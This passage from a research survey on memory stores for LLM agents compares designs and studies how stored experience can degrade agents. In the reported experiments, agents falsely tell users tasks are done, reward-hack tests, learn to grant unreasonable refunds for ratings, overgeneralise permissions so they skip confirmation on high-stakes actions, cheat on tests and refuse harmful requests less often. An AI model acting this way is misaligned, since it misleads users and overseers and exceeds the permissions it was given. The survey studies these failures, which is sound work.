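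Lessons seem to help most when they come from a task that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. On WebArena, lessons from tasks where most attempts succeeded came with a gain of 23.0 points on later tasks, compared with 13.0 points where most attempts failed and 3.3 points where all eight failed. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because a task the agent fails eight times probably resembles other tasks that are too hard for it.

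### Whole trajectories, short lessons or long playbooks

Storing a whole trajectory takes no extra work, but the trajectory takes up a lot of context. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, with Synapse, which stores trajectories as examples, and with a memory of workflows. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on 684 WebArena tasks, the agent solved 40.5% without memory, 42.1% with trajectories, 44.1% with workflows and 48.8% with lessons. The lessons also shortened the average attempt from 9.7 steps to 8.3.

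A lesson can also be too short. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn of "brevity bias", in which a model that repeatedly revises a prompt ends up with generic advice and loses details such as how a particular tool behaves. ACE therefore keeps the details and leaves the model to pick out what matters. On AppWorld this raised the input per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000. But a provider can reuse its computation for text that appears in every prompt, which cut the cost of the input by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1. The researchers accept that some tasks don't need so much text. HotpotQA, for example, often benefits more from brief instructions on how to find and combine evidence.

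How the agent arrives at a lesson may matter more than the lesson's length. Song and colleagues tested two ways of writing lessons on WebArena, in both cases adding every new lesson to the store and deleting nothing. The agent solved 64.2% of the tasks with no memory, 61.3% when the model summarised each attempt separately, and 70.1% when the model compared the attempts first. The two stores may also have differed in the number and length of their entries, so comparison may not explain the whole gap. There is still good reason to expect comparison to help, because an agent that looks at only one attempt cannot distinguish "a bad route from a good route walked badly", in the words of Hippo's prompt for writing reflections.

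### Stating when a lesson applies

Most lessons are true only under certain conditions, which the agent may not notice until two lessons conflict. In one of Hippo's examples, the agent had to find the customer with the most completed orders in an online shop. One reflection was to add up the shop's order-count report, and another was to use the list of orders, filtered to completed ones. The report has no such filter, so it also counts orders that were never completed.

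Hippo combined the two into one lesson. The agent should use the filtered list for questions about orders with a particular status, and the report only when every status counts. On the next task, which asked who had the second-most completed orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this lesson and in two of eight without memory.

Conditions are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. The lesson about shipping charges is to give each item its share of the shipping cost. This worked for the question about home decoration, but an equal split was wrong for another spending question, and all eight attempts at that question failed.

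*RIZZ* (2026) handles conditions by keeping several playbooks: local ones for narrow groups of tasks, others for families of related tasks, and a global one. A rule moves into a broader playbook only if there is evidence that it works across different groups, because a rule that helps with one family of tasks may hurt performance on another. The drawback is that the system must also decide which playbook a new task belongs to.

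### Finding an entry again

Most systems retrieve entries by embedding similarity, as Voyager does with its programs. ReasoningBank retrieves the lessons from the single most similar earlier task. But a similar entry may not be useful. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can still look highly relevant, so similarity alone can't show whether an entry is still true.

Hippo finds the five most similar lessons, then has the model choose one or none. Song and colleagues tested this on 752 WebArena tasks. For 363 of these, the store held a lesson from another task built on the same template, which they counted as a match. For the other 389, the right choice was to retrieve nothing.

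| Method | Found a match when there was one | Retrieved nothing when there was no match |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar lesson | 59.8% | 0% |
| Most similar lesson, if similarity is at least 0.65 | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| Keyword search | 66.4% | 0.8% |
| Model chooses from the whole store | 47.8% | not reported |
| Model chooses from the five most similar | 75.2% | 62.0% |

The model chose better from five lessons than from the whole store, so the similarity search is useful as a first filter. But in 38% of the tasks that had no matching lesson, Hippo put a lesson from a different kind of task into the context. Such a lesson can sometimes help. A lesson about checking the price range of a brand's printers also worked for Amazon Basics and Sephora products, raising success from one of 16 attempts to all 16.

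Another option is to learn from results which entries are worth retrieving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store three things in each entry: the kind of request it came from, the experience itself, and a number $Q$ that estimates how well attempts go when the entry is in the context. The system first discards entries that are not similar enough to the new task. It then ranks the rest by

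$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{similarity} + \lambda\, Q$$

after putting both quantities on the same scale. When the attempt ends with reward $r$, the system updates every entry it used:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each result moves the estimate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and an entry starts at 0.5. A success ($r = 1$) raises its value to 0.6, and a failure ($r = 0$) after that lowers it to 0.48. Over many attempts, $Q$ becomes an average that gives recent results more weight.

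This average keeps fluctuating. If the kinds of task stay the same, the variance of $Q$ ends up at no more than $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of the reward. For an entry whose attempts succeed half the time, the standard deviation is about 0.17 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Its value will often be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.67, so small differences between entries mean little.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a memory store on one set of tasks, froze it, and tested the agent on new tasks from three benchmarks. The average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with ordinary similarity search and 79.4% with MemRL. In a separate test on operating-system tasks, weighting similarity and value equally worked better than using either alone. On a set of hard computer-science questions, putting three entries in the context worked better than putting in one or five.

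The learned values also tracked success closely. The agent succeeded on 21.5% of tasks in the group with the lowest values and 88.1% in the group with the highest. This doesn't prove that the high-value entries caused the successes, because an entry used mostly on easy tasks will also get a high value. When several entries are in the context, they all receive the same credit, so a useless entry can gain value by appearing with a useful one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem as a limitation.

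### Adding, rewriting and deleting

The simplest way to maintain a store is to have the model rewrite all of it after each task, as Dynamic Cheatsheet does. But a single rewrite can lose most of the contents, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues found on AppWorld. After 60 steps their store had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote it as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a store.

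ACE avoids this by having the model propose only a few new or changed items, which ordinary code merges into the rest of the playbook, so one bad update cannot erase everything. On FiNER, ACE also needed less time and money to learn from the test questions, about an hour and a half and $2.90, compared with 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

Hippo's update ablation suggests that rewriting individual entries can also be harmful. Song and colleagues left the comparison of attempts unchanged and varied only how new lessons entered the store.

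| How the store changes | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Only adds lessons | 70.1% |
| May rewrite, merge or delete any old lesson at each update | 54.6% |
| Adds new lessons and deletes the ones they replace | 72.9% |
| No memory | 64.2% |

The second version gave the model the most freedom and did nearly ten points worse than no memory. A likely reason is that each rewrite can lose a detail or a condition, and these losses add up. Hippo can also change its advice, but by writing a new lesson and deleting the old one, so all other lessons keep their exact wording.

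Deleting gained only 2.8 points in this test, but it mattered more in a longer one. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through a long series of software tasks. They periodically tested the agent on the first 50 tasks, to see what it had retained, and on 50 tasks it had never seen. The table shows the results after 400 tasks.

| Store | Entries | First 50 tasks | 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
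| Hippo | 83 | 86% | 82% |
| Hippo without deletion | not reported | 72% | 66% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 270 | 62% or less | 60% or less |
| ReasoningBank | 665 | 62% or less | 60% or less |

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank helped at first, but by this point they did worse than the agent without memory on both sets of tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowded out useful older ones, and that the agents kept retrieving incorrect lessons.

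Deletion explains only part of Hippo's lead. Even without it, Hippo was at least 10 points ahead of the other two systems on the first 50 tasks and 6 points ahead on the new ones, presumably because its lessons were already better. Deletion added another 14 points on the first 50 tasks and 16 on the new ones. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because they amount to seven or eight tasks out of 50, and all the systems followed the same single order of tasks.

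*Textual Stochastic Gradient Descent* reaches a similar conclusion for competition mathematics. Its system adds a note when it fails a problem, corrects notes that misled it and removes redundant ones. It accepts a change only if the change also helps on similar problems. Accuracy rose substantially while the store shrank from hundreds of notes to about thirty.

### Testing an entry before storing it

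*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month after Hippo, introduced Anchor, a method that tests whether an entry changes the agent's behaviour before storing it. After each attempt, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad, and writes a hint about it. Anchor then returns to the moment of each decision and computes the probability of every available action with and without the hint in the context, without carrying out any of them.

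To measure how much the hint changed these probabilities, Anchor uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities without and with the hint, and $\bar P$ is their average, then

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{\bar P(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P'(a)\log_2\frac{P'(a)}{\bar P(a)}$$

This is 0 if the hint changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Anchor requires at least 0.05 for a hint about a good decision and 0.12 for a hint about a bad one. Suppose there are two possible actions, each with a probability of 50%. A hint that raises a good action to 80% scores 0.073 and passes. A hint that lowers a bad action to 20% gets the same score but fails because its threshold is higher.

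The change must also go in the right direction. A hint about a good decision must make that action more likely and leave it as the top choice, while a hint about a bad decision must make the action less likely or put another action on top. This condition mattered far more than the size of the change. Yin and colleagues built stores from 200 AlfWorld household tasks with Qwen3.5-27B, then tested the stores on other tasks without further learning.

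| Which hints enter the store | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| All of them | 73.4% |
| Those that change behaviour enough | 74.9% |
| Those that change it enough and in the right direction | 96.3% |

The full test left 41% fewer entries than storing every hint. Success fell to 86.8% without the hints about bad decisions and to 83.8% without those about good ones, so both kinds were useful. In the same experiment, ExpeL reached 82.8%, ReasoningBank 80.4% and Reflexion 91.8%. Reflexion is simpler than Anchor, yet it achieved much of Anchor's lead over the weaker systems on these tasks.

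Anchor and Hippo catch different mistakes. Anchor can reject a sensible-sounding hint that has no effect or pushes the agent the wrong way, which Hippo never checks directly. But Anchor relies on the model's own labels for which decisions were good, so a hint that reinforces a mislabeled bad decision can pass. Hippo has more evidence about which decisions led to success because it compares eight attempts, but this requires running eight times as many attempts as Anchor.

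Anchor also needs the probability of each action, which some commercial models don't reveal, and a list of possible actions to compare. In AlfWorld it scored only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so the scores couldn't show whether a hint made the agent pick up the right object. Hippo needs only the model's text, so it works with closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same tasks. They could also be combined, with Hippo writing a lesson from several attempts and Anchor's replay testing it before it is stored.

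## When stored experience makes an agent worse

Stored experience can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In tests by Song and colleagues, this happened with Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank after 400 software tasks. Some entries do harm because they are out of date. Others were wrong from the start, or record behaviour that earned good feedback but that nobody wanted. These problems can arise without an attacker, though outsiders can also plant false entries.

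### Tools that change without warning

An agent that has scheduled a meeting through a calendar service knows which fields the service expects, but that knowledge becomes outdated if the service renames a field. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes, using a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants is `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. Other changes keep the field but alter what a number means, so that priority 4 is the lowest in one version and the highest in the other.

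The changes are silent because the service accepts an outdated request and replies as if it were correct. If an agent sends `attendees` to the version that expects `guests`, the service ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants. Xu and colleagues cite tests of five live interfaces, four of which also ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

Agents in two groups first completed a task themselves, then received a second task of the same kind. One group stayed on the same version, and one switched to the other version. A third group started with the second task. Six models ran 12,624 episodes across all the experiments.

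| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess how months were numbered. They always got the month right when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Experienced agents knew the numbering because the user's first request had stated it. Nobody told them when the service changed, and a person might well have made the same mistake.

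Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. They could have found the correct answer with one search, and in some runs the tool's definition, already in the context, listed the new field.

In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done. The failure showed only in the service's own records, for example as a meeting without participants.

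### Why the agents stopped checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run. When the meaning of a number had changed, they searched it in 70% of runs. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched in at most 6% of runs. They copied their earlier request instead. One agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

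Agents with outdated experience did worse the more they had practiced. They succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Storing the experience as notes or skills reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When a task required information from the earlier task, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points if it was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points if it was in notes or skills.

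Xu and colleagues have not established why experience has this effect, but copying seems to be part of it. When they wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step too, and their success with outdated experience rose to 88%. Agents might therefore pick up the habit of checking from stored experience, along with the procedure. Experiments that use memories written by researchers can also miss the problem for this reason.

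### What the remedies cost

With complete documentation, telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Putting an instruction to read the documentation in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) lowered success to 29%. The agents followed it on the first task but almost never on the second. The instruction worked when it came directly after the user's request, if the documentation contained the answer.

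| Added to the request | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | None |
| "Read the documentation first" | 99% | 25% | 3.6 model calls per task instead of 2.9, even if nothing has changed |
| "Check the stored result afterwards" | 91% | 69% | 6.5 to 10.6 model calls per task, against about 3 with valid experience |

Checking the result is the safer remedy because it does not depend on the documentation, but it at least doubles the number of model calls. Having the service return the stored record after every change takes fewer calls. This raised success from 45% to 79%, at 4.6 calls per task. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a record that was visibly wrong and did nothing about it.

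The services were artificial and each changed in only one way, whereas real updates often change several things and cause at least some errors. The agents also ran in a very simple harness. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its result after every change without being told to and nearly always recovered, so a model that checks its results, or a harness that requires it to, could avoid much of the damage.

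### Errors that agents copy from themselves

An agent can copy a stored mistake as readily as an outdated procedure. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, which they call experience-following. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the harness then stores the new attempt, the memory holds two bad examples instead of one.

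The researchers tested one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly under different rules for adding attempts to the store.

| What the agent adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
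| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents that stored every attempt performed worse than agents that stored none, even though the hospital agent ended up with more than 2,400 records instead of 100. To check that errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, or those that a language model approved, the gap between the versions with original and corrected outputs widened over time.

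This problem shows up as a success rate that stays flat or falls while the agent's outputs grow more like the ones it has stored. The best rule in the table needs correct answers, which most deployed agents do not have. Most of the tests also used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the differences on network attacks were slight.

Errors in written lessons may be harder to remove. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson leads the agent to act badly, and the agent later writes a new lesson from the record of that attempt. Deleting the first lesson does not break the cycle, because the record it influenced is still stored.

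Their alternative keeps trajectories and results, writes fresh advice for each task when it seems useful, then discards the advice. They compared it with a version that stored the advice for later tasks. With Llama 4 Scout, discarding the advice raised success on AlfWorld household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, success rose only from 92.7% to 96.0%.

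Whether storing lessons helped or hurt depended on the model. With Llama, ExpeL, which stores written insights, scored 7.2% on the household tasks, against 29.3% for an agent with no memory. With Qwen, it scored 88.0% against 70.4%. A weaker model probably writes worse lessons and is less able to recognise a bad one. This may also explain why stored lessons did worse than stored trajectories in most of these tests, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found the reverse with ReasoningBank.

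The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker than the evidence that discarding advice helps. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that suspect lessons tended to follow earlier suspect lessons, but difficult tasks could produce the same pattern if the agent repeatedly drew bad lessons from them.

### New lessons that displace old ones

An agent can also get worse at old tasks even when every new entry is correct. Lessons for new tasks replace older ones if the store has limited space, and otherwise compete with them for a place in the context. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* with a store of mathematical strategies in the style of Dynamic Cheatsheet. Two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, first built notes on counting and probability, prealgebra and number theory, then continued with geometry.

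Average accuracy on the older subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the researchers protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. These changes are small, since 2.3 points is about five problems in a test set of 200, and the agent learned from just 30 problems per subject.

In a second experiment, the store held at most 30 skills and dropped the least used when it was full. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry and then to number theory, it used its older skills less and less. Merging similar skills and protecting useful ones raised final accuracy by 0.3 to 2.6 points. But both models gained most in number theory, the most recent subject, so the improvement cannot come only from preventing forgetting.

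The difference was larger when an agent rewrote its own workflow, meaning its prompts and the order of its steps. After GPT-5.1 had adapted a workflow to difficult customer-service tasks, the agent solved 41.8% of the simple ones. When the researchers made the agent preserve the main features of the original workflow, it solved 52.8%. The unrestricted workflow had accumulated extra validation steps, some of which rejected good actions. Yu and colleagues also found forgetting in models that trained themselves, but those models were not frozen.

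Average success on current tasks can hide a decline on earlier ones, since the agent may be improving on the new work. To detect the decline, developers have to set aside some early tasks and repeat them as the agent's memory changes.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

In the cases so far, the feedback has at least favored the intended behavior. In reward hacking, an agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Pan and colleagues (2024) call this in-context reward hacking when it happens through feedback loops during use and has harmful side effects.

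In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model wrote an essay, scored it under a different prompt, and revised it in response to its own comments. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria, and over repeated revisions the model's scores diverged from theirs.

Scores from programs that measure performance can also mislead an agent. An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that repeatedly revised code using test results. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of attempts to improve other algorithms, the agent raised its score on a quick test without improving the result on the real task. An agent that stores such a shortcut can reuse it on later tasks.

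Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50, but then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its score on a ten-question safety test had fallen sharply. This was a single run, but it shows how one misleading success can abruptly change an agent's behaviour. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that such shifts often reinforce themselves, because each rewarded deviation encourages the next.

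Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured an action that was wrong for the current user. In one, a medical agent whose calming advice had earned good ratings told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the ratings in more than 60% of cases. Without the stored history, none of the models chose the wrong action in any case. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figures do not show how often stored ratings lead agents astray in practice.

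### Harmless experience and unsafe actions

Stored experience can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the experience has nothing to do with safety. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. When asked to write harmful code with these strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% before, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding a note that the memories were "for reference only" raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

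One explanation is that lessons about completing tasks favour action over refusal. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases where lessons from ReasoningBank turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some lessons, such as instructions for lighting something in a house, were harmless where the agent had learned them but dangerous elsewhere.

Another explanation is that agents write lessons too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note for later sessions, and the researchers then gave it simulated high-stakes tasks where it should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step in fewer than 1% of episodes.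 With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%.

In an audit of 599 notes, 93% gave broader permission than the user had. The original conversation also made the agents less careful, though usually by less than the notes did. The breadth of a note did not reliably predict how often the agent would act unsafely, so reading the stored notes is not enough to find the problem.

Notes about repairing outdated software tests had a similar effect. Liang and colleagues gave the agents coding problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so that passing them required cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs with the notes and 29% without them. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by only 4 points, and the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, barely changed. The experiments mostly used Claude models. The harness also loaded every note automatically,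 whereas many deployed systems would have to retrieve the notes first.

### Risks that grow with the store

Counting an agent's unsafe responses over several months cannot show whether its memory caused them, because its tasks may also have changed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An agent with memory and one without it both accumulated violations as the emails became more sensitive.

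They therefore saved a copy of the store after every 200 interactions and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each copy. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved entry. They tested eight types of memory in simulated work at a medical practice and a university, and the rate of these violations generally rose as the store grew. It reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but stayed around 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent entries. The trend remained when they shuffled the interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

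The more an agent stores, the more chances it has to retrieve something that belongs in another context. It can put one patient's records in the wrong reply because they closely resemble another's. Summaries can also introduce errors. In one case, the memory combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

The researchers chose many of the test requests because at least one system had already failed on them, so the rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

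Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks for a mismatch between the request and the retrieved entries, such as a different person's name, before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations at the medical practice and 98% at the university. Judging from its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so a harness that removed every flagged entry would also discard much useful memory.

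## Testing whether the model uses what is stored

An agent can improve as its store grows without using the advice or scores in it. It may simply benefit from seeing examples of the right format. To find out, researchers change one part of the store, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the agent behaves differently. In the notation used earlier, the test swaps the retrieved entries $m$ for an altered version $m'$ and compares the model's action probabilities:

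$$p_\theta(a \mid x, o, m) \quad \text{with} \quad p_\theta(a \mid x, o, m')$$

If an agent relies on part of its stored memory, altering that part should change its behavior. Deleting the entries is a cruder test because it also shortens the prompt and removes its formatting. Replacing them with meaningless text of the same length removes their content without shortening the prompt, much like a placebo in a drug trial.

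### Answers and their scores

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model all its earlier answers to a task, each with a numerical score, and asked it to try again. In the main version, they alternately told the model to answer differently from every earlier attempt and to aim for a higher score. The prompt contained no written critiques.

One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)). GPT-4.1 played the game and also scored its own steps by judging whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of 100 puzzles, compared with 49% for independent attempts and 44% for Reflexion.

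Song and colleagues call this reinforcement learning. The answers improved as the record grew, and they got worse when the researchers removed the scores or showed the model only the last three attempts. But much of the gain in the Game of 24 could come from not repeating failed combinations, as with the ten-code lock. The researchers tried to rule this out with a version that had no scores and only told the model to answer differently. That version did significantly worse, but it also lacked the instruction to build on the best attempts, so the comparison changed two things at once.

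Another of their experiments is more convincing. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The score was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44 on average, and Reflexion reached 0.46. The model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds when its context included its earlier attempts and their scores. Since the scores were its only source of information about the real abstracts, it probably learned something from them. But it may partly have learned to write longer texts, which tend to contain more of the right words. The experiment did not include a version with false scores, which would have settled whether the scores caused the gain.

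### Flipping the scores

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using two sets of programming problems (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 40 tasks from each, with up to ten earlier attempts and their scores in its context. A program's score was the share of tests it passed. The researchers then flipped the scores so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best, replaced them with random values, or removed them.

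All these versions did clearly better than a model with no record, and their improvement curves were almost the same. Flipping the scores slightly lowered performance on the programming problems. On HumanEval+, true scores beat no scores by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.6 to 13.0. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit from the scores, but not a moderate one.

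In this experiment each version built up its own store, so both the stored attempts and the scores differed between versions. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave the model the same five attempts in every version and changed only the scores. They tested six models on 60 programming problems, for a total of 360 pairs of task and model.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| No better than without stored attempts | 213 |
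| Better, but flipped or random scores worked at least as well as true ones | 133 |
| Better, and true scores worked best | 14 |

If the three versions were equally good and never tied, the one with true scores would come first by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49, compared with the 14 observed. Many pairs probably tied, for example because every version solved the problem, and a tie doesn't show whether the model used the scores. In the experiment with growing stores, true scores worked best in half of the MBPP+ tasks that improved. So the scores may matter somewhat more than the figure of 14 suggests.

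### Copying what is in the context

If the scores contributed so little, most of the improvement must have come from the stored attempts. To see how the attempts helped, Kwon and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-9B wrote a program with the same structure as one of ten stored programs.

| What the model receives | Outputs that match a stored program |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Stored programs without scores | 34.3% |
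| Stored programs with true scores | 30.5% |
| Stored programs, all with a score of zero | about 27% |
| True scores and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary instead of the programs | about 12% |

Showing the model the programs more than doubled the repetition, and neither bad scores nor a direct instruction reduced it much. An agent that stores its failed attempts so that it can avoid them may therefore repeat them more often. Reflexion-style written summaries did not increase repetition in this way.

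The researchers also measured how much a stored program $\tau$ raises the probability that the model writes it again:

$$\Delta = \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x, M) - \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x, M \text{ without } \tau)$$

For the worst program in the store, $\Delta$ averaged 0.416 over the program's tokens when no scores were shown, so each token became about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding the true, low score reduced $\Delta$ to 0.360, and falsely marking the program as the best raised it to 0.474. The model responded to the scores in the right direction, but a low score offset only a small part of the effect of seeing the program. The order of the entries mattered more than the scores. When the best program came last in the store, the model repeated it in 13.2% of outputs instead of 3.0%, while flipping its score changed the rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

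Damaging the stored attempts barely changed the model's score on MBPP. The model scored 0.245 out of 1 with its own earlier attempts in the context, 0.243 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the lines of those attempts, and 0.242 when they inserted an error that stopped the programs from running. With attempts at a different problem, the score fell to 0.122. They conclude that attempts have to come from the same task but need not make sense. Their ScienceWorld results support only part of this, because the model did about as well there with attempts at other tasks as with attempts at the same task.

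### Why the two results differ

Song and colleagues showed that a record of answers and scores can work better than written self-criticism. They compared whole methods, so their experiments give less evidence about which part of the record is responsible. Kwon and colleagues isolated the scores, but mostly with one small model. Their other models were small or mid-sized, and their main experiments contained no written reflections, so the results may not apply to the largest models or to agents that store lessons.

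Differences in the feedback may also matter. In ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues put a reward after each action that earned one, so the model could see which steps had helped. The prompt used by Kwon and colleagues gave only the total for each attempt, so the model had to work out where the points came from. When they replaced these totals with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words did more harm than flipping the numbers had, so words may be easier for models to use.

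I would expect scores to matter most when the model cannot judge an answer without them.

A model can often tell whether a short program is sensible by reading it, but it cannot know the wording of an abstract it has never seen. To rule out prior knowledge, *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) had a Llama model sort bank customers' questions into categories with meaningless labels, so that it could learn the right label only from the rewards. Accuracy stayed at about 2% in the simplest set-up but rose from 3% to 58% in the best modified one. Rewards in the context can therefore teach a model something new, though simply listing them may not be enough.

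### Replacing lessons with symbols

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to written lessons. They tested four memory systems with 13 models in nine environments. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory (a shared store for teams of agents) provide both past trajectories and lessons, while ReasoningBank provides only lessons.

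The table shows how they altered one set of lessons about searching Wikipedia.

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Advice to check exact names and to add a person's role to an unsuccessful search |
| Empty | The usual introduction with nothing after it |
| Corrupted | The same advice with some words replaced by error codes |
| Irrelevant | General statements, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
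| Filler | Dots, asterisks and other symbols |

They also emptied the trajectories, shuffled their steps or replaced them with trajectories from unrelated tasks, and success often fell sharply. On AlfWorld household tasks, a G-Memory team using Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with the original store and 47.8% with trajectories from unrelated tasks. When the researchers replaced the lessons with symbols instead, it still succeeded 77.6% of the time. With GPT-5.2, success fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when they shuffled the steps in the team's own trajectories.

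Two differences between the studies may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that shuffled attempts work as well as intact ones. Kwon and colleagues kept the first and last steps in place and apparently kept each action with its observation, while the example from Zhao and colleagues separates actions from observations. The stored attempts in the reward study also came from the same task the model was attempting, so a single correct action could be useful wherever it appeared.

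Even in ReasoningBank, where the prompt contains lessons but no trajectories, the content of the lessons made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had a negligible effect and sometimes helped slightly. Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern. Some of the benefit of such a store may therefore come from having a structured block of text in the prompt.

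These tests could easily miss a modest effect. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, two equally good versions of an agent can differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance, or somewhat less if they are compared question by question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with the original ExpeL lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones, which is compatible with no effect or a small one. The 30-point drops on household tasks are too large to attribute to chance. The corrupted lessons are also weak evidence, because an agent could still understand most of the advice in the example.

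### Why agents may disregard lessons

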